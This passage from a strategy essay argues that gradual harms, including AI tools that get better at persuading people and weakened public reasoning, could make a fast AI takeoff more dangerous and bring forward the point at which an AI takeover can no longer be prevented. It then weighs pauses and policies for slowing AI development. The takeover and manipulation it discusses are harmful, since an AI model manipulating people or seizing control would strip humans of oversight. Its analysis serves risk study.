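Slow harm might make a takeoff more dangerous, which is the reverse of the amplification claim that a takeoff makes slow harm catastrophic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an openly speculative essay, expects AI to get better at persuading people gradually while defences also improve, so that public reasoning gets only somewhat worse. The essay argues that even this would matter, because a society that is worse at noticing and solving problems in general will be worse at noticing and solving those with AI. The point at which it is too late to prevent an AI takeover may come well before the takeover itself, and poorer reasoning brings that point closer even if AI improves no faster.

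The reversed claim avoids the main weaknesses of the original. The damage can build up for twenty years before the takeoff, so it doesn't matter that an 18-month takeoff leaves little time for erosion. The damage doesn't have to be permanent either. A society might be able to recover its judgement within a generation, but that would be too late for a takeoff next year. The permanent harm is the loss of control or the seizure of power that people fail to prevent.

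Speed still matters in this version, because a society could repair its courts and newspapers during a takeoff lasting 20 years but would have to manage with the institutions it already has if the takeoff lasted 18 months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty responses, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. A parliament that has lost its experts and its voters' trust would presumably be more likely to make such mistakes.

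A small amount of slow harm could therefore matter. Suppose a healthy society had a 20 percent chance of mishandling a takeoff disastrously, and a slightly weakened one had a 25 percent chance. The weakening would add five percentage points to the risk of an existential catastrophe, even if its visible effects were as minor as worse newspapers and duller essays. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

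There is little evidence that slow harm has weakened the relevant people and institutions. *Persuasion Tools* relies largely on its author's impression that public reasoning deteriorated over the previous decade, and the author gave only a 5 percent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. The measured effects of feeds and chatbots are mostly small and concern ordinary users. A few hundred people in companies and governments might make the most important decisions in a takeoff, and no experiment has tested whether their judgement has suffered. The White House accord of September 2026 suggests that, after two decades of social media, leaders can still act within months.

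The reversed claim, that slow harms make a fast takeoff more dangerous, is still the stronger of the two because it doesn't require harm to grow with capability or to become permanent by itself. It is also more modest, because slow harm would be one of several things that add to the danger, and a takeoff could end in catastrophe without it.

### Would slowing AI down reduce gradual harm?

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, according to the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The project's main concern is existential risk, so any reduction in gradual harm would be a side effect.

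The size of that effect depends on what slows down. A pause could cover anything from training bigger models to serving existing ones, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out. Most proposals restrict the development of new systems, which would leave today's feeds and chatbots running. One option on the AI Futures Project's list, as Gan describes it, would stop improvements to the most advanced systems and devote all computing power to serving customers. People might then use AI more. A pause on new models could also intensify competition for users, because companies would want as much of the market as possible before the pause ended. If they competed for people's time, gradual harm could increase.

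Some of Gan's other policies would also reduce exposure. Under the strictest, a company spends a year on safety research alone and serves no customers until the takeoff ends in month 30. That would prevent its AI from harming users during those months, but users would also lose its benefits. A less strict policy, which depends on safety research being more productive, pauses development for seven and a half months and then gives customers 39 percent of computing power, compared with 45 percent at full speed.

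A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), fits a model to three companies that race through the takeoff in 18 months. If one rule on research bound all three and served their joint interests, the takeoff would last 69 months. The White House accord requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race. Over 69 months, researchers could spend several years following students who use AI, and schools could act on the results. In 18 months, researchers would barely have time for the first round of the study.

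Slowing down would also give people more time to repair institutions before the most dangerous part of a takeoff. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it unfolds. Waiting makes sense for damage that people can repair afterwards, such as lost practice at writing essays, but less sense for damage to the institutions that would have to prevent a power grab.

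Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend pushing for a slow takeoff while directing today's safety research at a fast one, because a slow one would bring more help later. The same reasoning favours strengthening institutions now. For example, the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced AI, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. This would help in either a fast or a slow takeoff, and it wouldn't require rival companies or countries to agree on a pause.
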